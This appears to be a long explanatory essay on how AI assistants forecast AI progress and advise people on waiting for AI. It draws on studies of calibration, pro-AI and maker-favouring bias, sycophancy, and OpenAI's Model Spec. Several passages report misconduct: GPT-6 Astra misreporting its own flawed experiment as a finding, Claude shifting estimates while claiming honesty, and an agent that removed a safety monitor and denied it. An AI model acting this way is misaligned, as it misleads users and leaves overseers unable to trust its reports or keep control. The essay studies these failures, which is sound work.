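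Between those two points, the true probability rises by 82 percentage points, but the models' stated probability rises by only 46, a little over half as much as it should. People make the same mistake, and vanity isn't needed to explain it. A forecaster who didn't notice how hard each task was and said 60% every time would be overconfident about hard tasks and underconfident about easy ones.

If this carries over to questions about AI, an assistant could overclaim and underclaim in the same conversation. It might overestimate the chance of a cure for Alzheimer's disease by 2032, which is a hard question, and underestimate the chance that AI helps radiologists find more breast cancers, which it already does.

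Reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval. The five in the test had an average confidence of 53.5% and scored 54.2%, while the other six had an average confidence of 66.5% and scored 52.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly underconfident. This seems to conflict with the results on software repairs, where reasoning didn't help. A likely explanation is that the difficulty of a LifeEval question is clear from the question itself, since one year is obviously a narrow margin. The life tables may also have been in the models' training data. The difficulty of a software repair often lies in code the model has not yet read. Forecasts about later AI are probably more like the repairs, because the step that causes the delay may be one that nobody has thought of.

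### Judging its own work

A user who doubts a forecast will often ask the assistant how sure it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) gives a reason to distrust the reply. The researchers showed six models multiple-choice exam questions with one possible answer at a time, and measured each model's confidence that the answer was correct. They presented the same answer either as something the model had already said or as part of the user's message.

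The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers read the model's confidence from its internal probabilities, 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when the model chose from a list of phrases running from "very low" to "very high". One model's difference reached 46 points, so the paper's summary understates the maximum when it describes the effect as up to 26%, which is roughly the average for the phrase list. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model the researchers tested, showed differences of 8 to 22 points.

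The confidence figures were inflated. Only one of the four answers to each question is right, so a model's confidence in all four should add up to 100%. When the answers seemed to come from the user, the total averaged between 135% and 243%, depending on the method. When they seemed to be the model's own, it averaged between 198% and 315%.

This effect is the opposite of sycophancy, which would make a model trust the user's answer more. If an assistant has just told someone that AI will probably cure most cancers by 2035, asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation may produce an inflated confidence estimate. As a precaution, the user could open a new conversation and present the forecast as a claim to check. The experiments covered questions with known answers, so we can't be certain that this works for forecasts.

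Much of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In the same paper, that training raised accuracy by about 4 points but raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13 points. Formatting the questions as a chat added almost 3 more. Developers may be able to train models to assess themselves better.

Long pieces of work give a model more to misjudge. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave leading models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by hand as if an employee had submitted them. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task. In a follow-up the next month, *How good are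 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. If models also overrate long pieces of work because the work is their own, they would be poor judges of whether AI is ready to take over a job.

In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. So a model can also underrate AI, by mistaking a badly designed test for a limit on ability. People make this mistake too, so a report that AI can't do something deserves the same suspicion whether a person or a model wrote it.

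### No inside view of later models

An AI assistant has no special insight into where AI is going, though users might assume it does. It has only the public record up to the end of its training data, and no access to the design or test results of its successors. Even if it could examine its own workings perfectly, the results would describe only one model, which will soon be obsolete. Its developers usually find out what a new model can do by training and testing it. Some of their staff have used unreleased models, so they have better information about the near future of AI than the assistant does.

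An assistant is like a well-read person who has been out of contact for a year. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows how much it could have missed. The index combines Epoch AI's results from nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. The record was 155 in mid-December 2025. Eleven months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. An assistant whose data ended in December 2025 would therefore have missed a 19-point gain when answering a question in November 2026, almost as much as the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

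Like the field trials, research on overconfidence lags behind the newest models. Michael and colleagues published in 2026, but the models they tested included GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3, which came out in 2024. The newest models may well be better calibrated than those tested.

An assistant without a web search can still correct for part of this if it knows today's date. The index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so eleven months should have added about 13 points to the last record the assistant knew, for an estimate of 168. That would be 6 points too low, about a third of the error from assuming that nothing had changed.

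Measuring how well models forecast AI progress in general is harder. A question about an event from before the training data ended may only test the model's memory, so researchers have to ask about later events and wait for the results. Even then, a few successful forecasts could be luck. LifeEval avoids the wait because life tables give the true odds, but no similar table exists for AI progress.

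### What an outside forecast can rest on

A forecaster without inside knowledge can start from a measured trend. Epoch AI finds that the record score on its index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The rate is 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason.

The trend has changed before. In another analysis, Epoch AI put the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, a separate measure, sped up by 40% in October 2024. A forecast made in early 2024 by extending the old trend would now be far too low. Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above the newer trend, which might be the start of another acceleration or just one unusually good model.

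AI progress could speed up sharply if AI took over the work of improving AI, since each generation of models would help build the next one faster. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) tested from outside the companies whether AI can do this work, and found early evidence that it can't yet. That is a reason not to assume an explosion of progress in 2027, but the result applies only to present models, and the answer could change within the period a minister's budget covers.

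Progress could also slow if companies ran short of money, electricity or data. In a report on AI in 2030, Epoch AI examined these bottlenecks and judged that each could probably be overcome. It then projected what AI might do in four fields, including molecular biology, which is closer to what the malaria donor needs than a general index is. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, which is a reason to give its optimism slightly less weight, but most forecasters would reach similar conclusions by extrapolating the same public trends.

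A model's overall score on a general index can mislead people about its ability in particular fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A high overall score also doesn't guarantee good practical work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index, were among the six that fell short of the employee standard in Hong's test.

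### From a trend to a probability

Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a public model will score at least 185 on the index by 31 December 2027. The claim has a number, a date and an organization that will publish the result, so a forecaster can estimate how likely it is.

1. **Central estimate.** From Claude Fable 5.2's 174 in November 2026, there are a little under 14 months to go. At 14 points a year, that adds 16 points and gives 190. But that score may have been an outlier. A straight line through the record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026 reaches only 184 by the end of 2027. With no strong reason to prefer either figure, take the middle, 187.
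2. **Uncertainty.** The pace has changed before, so allow a standard deviation of 5 points a year, which comes to 5.7 points over the period. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's 90% intervals for recent models are about 3 points either way, a standard deviation of about 2. Together these make √(5.7² + 2²), or about 6 points.
3. **Probability.** The threshold of 185 is 2 points below the central estimate, or a third of a standard deviation. On a bell curve, the chance of reaching it is 63%.

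The chance depends heavily on the starting point. It is 80% with a central estimate of 190 and 43% with 184. An assistant should therefore say something like "about 60%, though 45% or 80% would also be defensible" rather than just "63%", which would look more precise than it is.

A forecasting question about Epoch's index should also specify which version counts, because published scores can shift slightly when Epoch recalculates them. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change to the statistics behind the index. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161 in the trend data and 162 in Lee's comparison, and a one-point shift could settle a close forecast.

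### From a benchmark score to deaths averted

The donor wants to know whether AI will save people from malaria, which kills roughly 600,000 a year. He doesn't need a score of 185, and neither does anyone else outside the industry. He might care about the claim that, by the end of 2035, a medicine or vaccine that such a model helped design will have prevented at least 100,000 malaria deaths.

To get there from the benchmark, we have to add the steps in between. The first row below comes from the calculation above, and the others are illustrative guesses. Each row is conditional on the previous steps having succeeded.

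| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model scores 185 by the end of 2027 | 43% | 63% | 80% |
| Such models help to find good candidates by the end of 2028 | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| At least one passes its trials and wins approval by 2033 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| It reaches enough people to prevent 100,000 deaths by the end of 2035 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| **All four** | **0.1%** | **3.4%** | **26%** |

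The middle figure for trials is fairly generous. If AI-designed drugs passed all three phases 19% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, there would be a 34% chance that at least one of two independent candidates succeeded, before allowing for the deadline.

The high estimate is about twice the low one for the benchmark score, but about 200 times the low one for the deaths. The range for deaths overstates the uncertainty, because the guesses are unlikely to be all too high or all too low. If their errors are independent, a fairer range is about 0.6% to 10%, which is still a 17-fold difference. Most of that uncertainty comes from the trials and the delivery, so a better forecast of AI progress would hardly narrow it. Even if the model were certain to reach 185, the middle estimate would only rise from 3.4% to 5.4%.

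The table leaves out some routes to success. A model that scores 180 might find the vaccine, or AI might improve one that people have already designed. A malaria researcher could also have good reasons to raise the guesses. But the assistant should be especially careful with a number this small. In LifeEval, where the true chance was about 10%, models' estimates averaged more than three times that. An assistant that skips the steps and gives the donor its general impression could easily say 30%.

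In January 2028 anyone will be able to look up whether a model has reached 185, but researchers will have to estimate how many deaths a vaccine has averted, because that depends on how many people would have died without it. Malaria deaths might also have fallen because of bed nets, older vaccines or a run of dry years, so two careful teams could disagree about whether the vaccine had averted more than 100,000 deaths.

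## Do models favour AI when they give advice?

An assistant that skips those steps and gives its general impression is relying on its attitude towards AI, which is too favorable on some subjects. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) reports three experiments on 11 models, covering career advice, salaries and college degrees. None of the questions was about waiting for later models, but the experiments do test whether models rate AI more highly than the facts support.

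### Prominence and bias

In the first experiment, each model answered 100 requests for a ranked list of five, such as the top five investment sectors right now. The requests covered investments, fields of study, careers and start-ups, and did not mention AI. AI still appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list of start-up ideas and fields of study, but in only 41% of the investment lists.

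Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias. A finding of bias requires a correct answer to compare with. The other two experiments had one, but nobody can say how often AI should appear in a list like this, and a sensible adviser in 2026 might well put it first. The wording may also have affected the results. Every request asked for the best or most promising options at present, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite unpublished work in which such wording made models recommend AI more often.

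For the second, they used US Labor Department records of jobs that employers wanted to fill with foreign workers. They matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs in the same occupation, state, industry and year, and asked the models to estimate each salary from the job title and a few other details. On average, the models overestimated AI salaries by 11.0% and the others by 3.5%, a difference of 7.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 8.8). The difference was in the same direction for all 11 models.

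The researchers then changed only the job title. An AI title raised the estimate by 10.2%. The AI jobs in this test actually paid 2.7% more, so the title raised the estimate by about 7.3% beyond the recorded difference in pay (1.102 ÷ 1.027).

The records give the prevailing wage, an official going rate for the occupation and area, but employers often pay more. If companies pay AI specialists well above that rate, part of the apparent overestimate is a real premium that the records don't include.

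The third experiment avoids this problem because it uses counts of actual degrees. The models estimated how many degrees and other qualifications a college program would award in a year, given the previous year's number and some facts about the college. Their estimates for AI programs were 28% too high compared with their estimates for similar programs in other computing fields (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%). General enthusiasm for technology can't easily explain that, since the comparison programs were also about computers.

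The percentage makes the error sound larger than it is, because many of the programs were tiny and about a third awarded no degrees that year. For a program that awarded three degrees, a 28% error on the researchers' scale is about one extra degree. The gap was also smaller, at 15%, when the models had a record from the previous year.

Nobody has tested whether a model inflates its forecasts about later AI by as much as an AI title inflated the salaries. If it did, a 26% chance of success would become about 29%. In the earlier example of a $200m project, waiting a year is worthwhile if the chance is at least 28%, so a bias of this size would change the advice only in close cases. Putting AI at the top of a list could do more harm. A donor who asks for the five most promising ways to fight malaria may see AI listed first and never ask how likely it is to work.

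Trabelsi and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or down to its minimum where they could, so an assistant that reasons at length might do better.

### A taste for AI-written text

Models also tend to prefer things described by a model. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) took 109 products from a shopping site and had models write new descriptions from the same facts. They then showed other models the human and AI descriptions of each product, in both orders, and asked which product to recommend.

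In the paper's 2025 version, the models tested each chose the product with GPT-4's description between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time. The result for scientific papers is harder to interpret because, in the 2024 version, the human judges also preferred GPT-4's abstracts to the originals. The models may partly have been responding to better writing.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed the 2025 data to see whether models favored their own writing in particular. The average difference was 1.9 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero, and the analysis would almost certainly have detected a five-point difference. Models seem to share a preference for AI-written text, so a second opinion from another company's model would not remove that preference.

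Preferring AI-written prose is different from overestimating what AI can do. But that preference could still bias an assistant towards waiting if a minister asks it to compare two proposals, and a consultant used a chatbot to write the one for waiting while an engineer wrote the one for building now without AI.

Trabelsi and colleagues cite a survey-based study by Bojic and colleagues (2025), in which language models expressed more positive attitudes towards artificial general intelligence than people did. As with the ranked lists, there is no correct answer to compare these attitudes with, so the people may have been too pessimistic rather than the models too optimistic.

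### Favoring the maker

The assistant's maker has an interest in the success of its own products, not just of AI in general. For *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to recommend an AI assistant. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did.

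Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested how models discuss bad news about their makers. They asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories involving those companies, using 25 kinds of question, and had other models grade how favorable the answers were. They calculated a partiality score for each company, where 0 means its models treat its scandals like any other company's and 1 would mean they are always as kind as possible to their maker and as harsh as possible to its rivals.

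*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) used a question closer to a deferral proposal, because answering it requires a forecast about AI. A user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. The answer should be the same whichever company the user names.

| Maker | Partiality on negative news | Chance of the bubble bursting when the user names the maker |
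|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 | Not tested |
| Anthropic | 0.05 | 2.3 to 6.5 points lower |
| OpenAI | 0.04 | No bias found |
| Google | None found | About 1.2 points higher |
| Meta and Alibaba | None found | Not tested |

Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the comparison may be unfair to Claude. One could also defend a lower figure for Anthropic on the grounds that the user was really asking about that company's prospects. But Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar lean in a second test, where that defence doesn't apply. The user quoted a post by Gary Marcus criticizing language models and asked how likely it was that such models, from any company, would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. The model's estimate was about 3 points higher when the post tagged Anthropic.

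Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest when answering the bubble question, but rarely said it had affected their estimate. This disclaimer is honest but incomplete, and the user still gets the same biased estimate.

A model can also show bias in the evidence it chooses. In another test, a user with an interesting job was offered a duller, better-paid one, and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a better one. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The paper is real, so a user who checked the reference would find nothing wrong. An assistant could mislead the malaria donor in the same way, by citing every promising AI vaccine and leaving out the trials that failed.

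The same research found a stronger bias, unrelated to companies, towards estimates that would help a good cause. Betley and colleagues asked models for their most accurate estimates of obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They also told the models that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and a bad cause if it fell on the other. They set the threshold at each model's usual answer, so about half of the estimates should have fallen on the good side. About 90% did for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 58% did for GPT-5.6. Claude's written reasoning often included claims that the estimate was honest, even as Claude revised it until it crossed the threshold.

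This kind of bias could make an assistant too pessimistic about AI. If a model learned in training that cutting climate budgets is harmful, it might lower its forecast of AI progress to discourage the minister from cutting hers. She would get a less accurate forecast even if the advice was right.

### Explaining the bias

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several causes of the pro-AI bias but test none of them. The text that models learn from contains a lot of excitement about AI. Later training rewards answers that people find helpful, agreeable or ambitious. Companies also tell their models that they are AI assistants, which might lead to something like self-interest.

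Parikh's experiments with brands show how to separate the first two. Some developers release a copy of their model after each stage of training, so he could see when a preference appeared. A copy trained only to predict text already tended to continue "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox, although Chrome is far more popular. The largest change usually came later, in preference training, when developers show the model pairs of answers and train it towards the better one. In the three model families he tested, that stage made the models 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose the brand that models now tend to recommend over the market leader.

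The preference data contained almost no brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers for one model family, the preferred answer named the recommended brand only three times. Parikh suspects the change came from the preferences of the models that judged which answers were better, and he found some support for this in one family. The change also affected choices that didn't involve brands. When he asked one model to choose a sauce, its probability of saying pesto rose from 5% before any of the later training to 67% after preference training.

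A model can learn a systematic preference from examples that seem unrelated to it, even if neither the model nor its developer has a motive for it. A preference for AI could arise this way, though nobody has yet traced the salary and degree errors to a stage of training.

Self-interest is harder to test. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match each word in a list of good and bad words with one of two AI systems. On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o matched 98% of the words in favor of itself over Gemini. Through the interface that programmers use, where the model wasn't told what it was, the figure was 53%, about chance. It rose to 94% when the researchers told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when they told it that it was Gemini.

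So GPT-4o preferred whatever name it had been given, not OpenAI's actual product. This counts against the idea that training had fixed a loyalty to its real maker, at least on this task. But it is still self-preference, and we can't tell from the behavior alone whether it reflects self-interest or a habit learned from human writing, in which people usually speak well of themselves.

Self-interest doesn't explain other results well. Every company in the table would profit from kinder treatment, yet only some companies' models show the bias, and Google's lean slightly the other way. Models don't seem to favor their own prose over other models'. It is also unclear what a model would gain from overestimating a machine-learning engineer's salary. These results don't rule out a self-interested motive in some model, but ordinary training could produce all of them without one.

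A company could also have deliberately trained its models to protect its reputation. Finke and Casper list this as a possible explanation of their results, but they can't distinguish it from an accident of training or a goal that a model developed by itself. They found that the newest model from each of the four companies whose models showed partiality was the least partial. This may be progress, or the newer models may be better at recognizing a test.

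### How models discuss the problems themselves

A model with no bias about AI could still give a minister poor advice about postponing a problem if it misjudged the problem itself. In 2024, Hamish van der Ven and his students at the University of British Columbia asked four chatbots about the causes, consequences and solutions of nine environmental problems. According to his summary in *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* in UBC Magazine, the chatbots favored cautious, incremental solutions, such as wider use of sustainable technologies and more public education. They blamed governments much more often than businesses and avoided radical ideas such as giving up on endless economic growth.

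Whether that counts as bias depends on whether one thinks the radical ideas are good. The models are also old now. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 newer models the questions from a German survey of environmental attitudes. Nineteen scored higher than the average German on both concern for the environment and beliefs about it, and only four scored lower on both. One survey statement was that the industrialized world has long since reached the natural limits to growth, so at least some newer models may accept ideas that the older chatbots avoided. But agreeing with an idea on a questionnaire is easier than raising it unprompted, and the newer study did not test whether models would raise such ideas themselves.

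Models that express green attitudes can still give low estimates of the harm from emissions. Kunkel and colleagues also asked models what a ton of carbon dioxide costs society and what emitting it should cost. Most answers were between €50 and €200, while the German Environment Agency, where two of the researchers work, puts the climate damage at €300. An assistant that used €150 instead of €300 would double a project's estimated payback period, which would make deferral look much more attractive even if the assistant never mentioned AI. The researchers warn against reading too much into these answers, because models handle such valuations poorly.

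Models also tend to overlook spending that a government has already committed to. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas. On average, the models gave pensions about 15%, whereas European governments spend 40–45% of their social budgets on them. The models gave employment about twice its real share and housing about four times.

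The format may explain much of this. The researchers divided the areas into 72 smaller categories, including five for pensions and seven for housing. A model that spread the money evenly across them would have given pensions 7% and housing 10%. The prompt also described a housing shortage in both countries, so a model could reasonably have taken the task as a request for new priorities. Still, a minister has to keep paying pensions even if a model leaves them out, and she can't easily cancel a half-built power line.

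Such advice can influence people who disagree with it. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite an experiment by Fisher and colleagues (2024), in which people talked to a politically slanted model and then divided a government budget. Their choices moved towards the model's slant even when they had started from a different position.

### A conversation with Claude

*Discussion with Claude on AI and global warming* (Friedman, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a November 2026 conversation that comes close to the subject of deferral. Friedman was discussing news articles on climate modeling with Claude Opus 5.5, and asked whether the argument was that AI's benefits to science outweigh its emissions. Claude agreed that it was, but pointed out that climate research uses a tiny share of AI computing, while the growth in emissions comes from commercial products such as chatbots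 and advertising.

It then said that people have known for years roughly what meeting the Paris targets requires, and that "the bottleneck has been political and economic, not scientific". It added that better climate models mostly help people adapt, for example by showing where to build flood defenses.

This is a good answer for clean electricity, but it is too sweeping for carbon removal and fusion, which still need discoveries. It also shows no sign of pro-AI bias, since a model that favoured its maker's industry would be unlikely to separate the benefits of AI for science from the emissions of commercial chatbots.

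But one conversation shows only that Claude can answer like this. Even if it did so only 5% of the time, such an answer could appear on the first try, and people are more likely to post conversations they find interesting. Friedman also didn't ask whether to wait for AI. If he had begun by saying that AI would soon fix the climate and that present efforts were a waste of money, Claude might have been more likely to agree.

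### When the user already wants to wait

Kunkel and colleagues measured this kind of sycophancy on environmental questions. They repeated the survey after telling three models about the user's job or beliefs, for example that the user was a chief financial officer or worked for an environmental group. Across the two 10-point scales for concern and beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers moved by an average of 1.93 points, Grok 4.1's by 1.63 and GPT-5.2's by 0.74.

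A two-point shift is large, since the scores of all 31 models lay between about 6 and 10 on each scale. Claude's answers shifted more when the user claimed a role than when the researchers told Claude to play that role (1.68). An assistant may have good reason to discuss costs with a financial officer. But the survey also included a question about whether climate change threatens livelihoods in Germany, and the answer doesn't depend on the user's job.

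Betley and colleagues found some sycophancy in numerical estimates too. In a variant of the giraffe question, the estimate decided whether the user or a friend would choose which charity received a donation. Claude models' estimates were biased towards the answer that let the user choose. Gemini's were much less biased, and GPT's showed no such bias.

Sycophancy seems to come at least partly from later training. Kunkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which human judges tended to prefer sycophantic answers, so training on such ratings would reward agreement. Parikh cites a 2026 experiment by Blank and colleagues, who found that sycophantic agreement appeared during preference training in one of the models Parikh studied.

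None of these experiments involved a user who hoped to hear that AI would make present effort unnecessary. For such a user, sycophancy and a pro-AI bias would both make the assistant's forecast more optimistic. This might happen when someone who dreads bowel cancer screening tells the assistant that AI will surely replace it soon. Someone who distrusts AI and asks whether it will replace screening might get a less optimistic forecast, because the two biases would partly cancel out.

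## What a good answer contains: developers' rules and four worked replies

Some AI companies publish rules for how their assistants should behave, and parts of these rules apply when a user hopes to hear that AI will make present effort unnecessary. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its rules the Model Spec and revised them on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. The discussion below covers only OpenAI's rules, and other companies' assistants may work under different ones.

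### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI built the updated Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. A proposal to leave a present problem to future AI seems to be one of those situations. Neither OpenAI's longer account from March, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), nor Newsroom America's summary of the revision, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), contains a rule about forecasting AI or waiting for it, so an assistant has to work from general rules.

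The most useful of these rules concern honesty and objectivity. OpenAI wants a model to be truthful about what it knows and what it is uncertain about, and to approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular point of view. The model shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks the person wants to hear. If the patient hints that AI will soon replace screening, for example, the model shouldn't treat the hint as a request for an optimistic forecast.

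OpenAI's earlier Model Spec, published in October 2025, has detailed rules on uncertainty. In it, OpenAI (2025) told models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would affect what the user does, and more explicitly when the stakes are high. Individual rules may have changed since, but that version is probably still a fair guide to the company's approach, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Spec similar in philosophy and practice.

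OpenAI also ranked possible answers, with a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. The ranking is sensible, but OpenAI gave no weights, and the order alone isn't enough to make a model calibrated. Suppose a trainer gave the five outcomes 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. A model with a probability *q* of being right would average 4*q* − 2 points for a confident answer and 2*q* − 1 for a hedged one, so confident answers would score best whenever *q* was above one half. If a confident wrong answer lost 6 points instead of 2, confident answers would score best only when *q* was above about 83%.

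Another of the 2025 rules would get in the way of a good answer. Models were to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them. If an assistant tells the minister that AI "might" make clean energy much cheaper, she can't tell whether it means 10% or 60%, and nobody can check later whether it was right. The rule had the lowest level of authority, so context could override it, and a question about a national budget seems a good enough reason. The assistant usually doesn't need percentages when answering a patient who hasn't asked about odds.

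In 2025, OpenAI told its models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI or any other model maker. In its example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should point out that the free plan may be enough. In March 2026, OpenAI added that it intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit, and repeated a promise never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity.

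These rules deal with sales pitches and deliberate manipulation. A hopeful forecast about AI in 2036 isn't a sales pitch, and a model could learn to make such forecasts without anyone at the company intending it. OpenAI accepts that training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with the Spec. The rule most relevant to these forecasts is probably the one against steering users, which in 2025 covered selective emphasis and omitting relevant facts.

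The revised Spec says more about the user's right to choose. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model can help people consider consequences they have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their decision. OpenAI also defines care to include attention to the circumstances of everyone affected. This matters for the donor's question because the families who need the nets aren't in the conversation.

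All of this describes OpenAI's aims. The company admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin notes that only a week before the revision, OpenAI reported that an agent had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

An assistant could disclose to users that its maker profits from optimism about AI. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah find in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy meant to limit the harm from conflicts of interest includes disclosure.

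Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that people generally don't discount a biased adviser's advice enough, even when they know about the conflict. Disclosure can also make the adviser more biased. He may feel morally free to exaggerate once he has warned the client, and he has a strategic reason to exaggerate if he expects the client to discount his advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments.

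Suppose an adviser believes a technology has a 20% chance of success but gains if his client invests in it. If he hides this conflict of interest, he says 30% and the client believes him. When he discloses it, he says 45%, and the client subtracts 10 points to be safe and ends up at 35%, which is further from the adviser's real estimate.

The experiments had mixed results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harmful effects. But they distrust many of the experiments in which disclosure works well, because these make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, had advisers describe the values of jars of coins to clients and gave them an incentive to talk up one jar. They argue that mandatory disclosure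 can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Competition will probably do less to keep AI forecasts honest, because users can't check them the way a client can count the coins in a jar. Nobody can score a forecast for 2036 until 2036, and by then the company will have replaced the assistant many times. Users can at least get a second opinion from another model for almost nothing and without offending anyone, though that model may share the first one's bias.

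Moral license and strategic exaggeration are explanations of human behavior and may not apply to language models. But insufficient discounting is the listener's error, so it applies whoever gives the advice. A user who hears "my developer profits from optimism about AI" doesn't know how much to discount the assistant's answer. The right discount might even be zero, if training has already made the assistant too modest. The experiments with Claude on the AI bubble also showed that a model can mention its conflict of interest and still give the biased estimate.

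The assistant should tell the user which way its estimate may be wrong and how to check it. It should also give the date its information ends, because being a year out of date may skew the estimate more than any bias toward its developer.

Disclosure is a distraction when the advice would stay the same under a very different forecast. In the earlier example of a $200m project, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if AI has at least a 28% chance of success. If an assistant estimates 30%, a small bias could reverse its advice, and the user needs to know that. If it estimates 3%, a warning about overoptimism adds little. The patient should go to screening even if AI will transform cancer detection, so a remark about anyone's profits would only distract from the appointment.

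### Working out an answer

An assistant can't remove its own biases during a conversation, but the following steps would reduce the damage they do.

1. Name the exact claim. "AI will fix the climate" has no date and nobody could check it. "AI will make new clean power a third cheaper by the end of 2036" is a claim that can turn out false.
2. Separate discovery from delivery, and list what people would have to do in between.
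3. Give a probability, with a date and the evidence for it.
4. Work out what waiting would cost and who would bear that cost.
5. Look for steps that are worth taking whether or not the AI arrives.
6. Explain what would change the advice, preferably something the person can check within a year or so.
7. Leave the decision to the person.

A good answer lists the intermediate steps before giving a probability, because models tend to be overconfident about hard questions and the list shows how hard the question is. The assistant should usually work more on estimating the harm from waiting than on the forecast, since that harm depends largely on facts it can look up, such as how many people malaria kills each year. If waiting would be a mistake even if AI were certain to succeed, the assistant doesn't need a forecast. It can say that waiting would be a mistake and write one sentence about the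 future of AI.

The reply can be much shorter than the work behind it. Someone who asks a casual question about a medical test doesn't want to read seven steps, so the assistant should open with its advice and include only what could change the person's mind.

OpenAI usually teaches its rules by example, with a good reply beside a bad one. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the newest examples is that many have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. Deferral proposals are often difficult, and each needs two bad replies because an assistant can err by overclaiming or by dismissing AI. The probabilities in the replies below are illustrative guesses.

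### The energy minister

The minister has to find savings and asks whether she can cut the budget for clean power and grid connections because AI will probably make clean energy much cheaper within about ten years. The left-hand column below is a complete reply.

| The reply, sentence by sentence | Purpose |
|---|---|
| I would keep paying for the grid connections, but you could probably postpone some of the power projects that take longest to pay for themselves. | Answers the question first, and helps her find savings |
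| I'd put the chance that AI makes new clean power a third cheaper in your country by the end of 2036 at about 25%. | Turns "much cheaper within about ten years" into a claim that someone can check |
| That assumes a 50% chance that the technology exists by 2031 and a 50% chance that companies can then build it widely within five years, since permits and construction are slow today. | Separates discovery from delivery, so that her staff can change either number |
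| If you keep emissions flat for ten years and then cut them to zero by 2051, you will emit about 40% more in total than if you start steady cuts now and finish in the same year. | Gives the cost of waiting, which does not depend on the 25% |
| New power lines and smart meters will be useful whatever kind of power station you end up with, so I'd protect those first. | Identifies work that pays off with or without AI |
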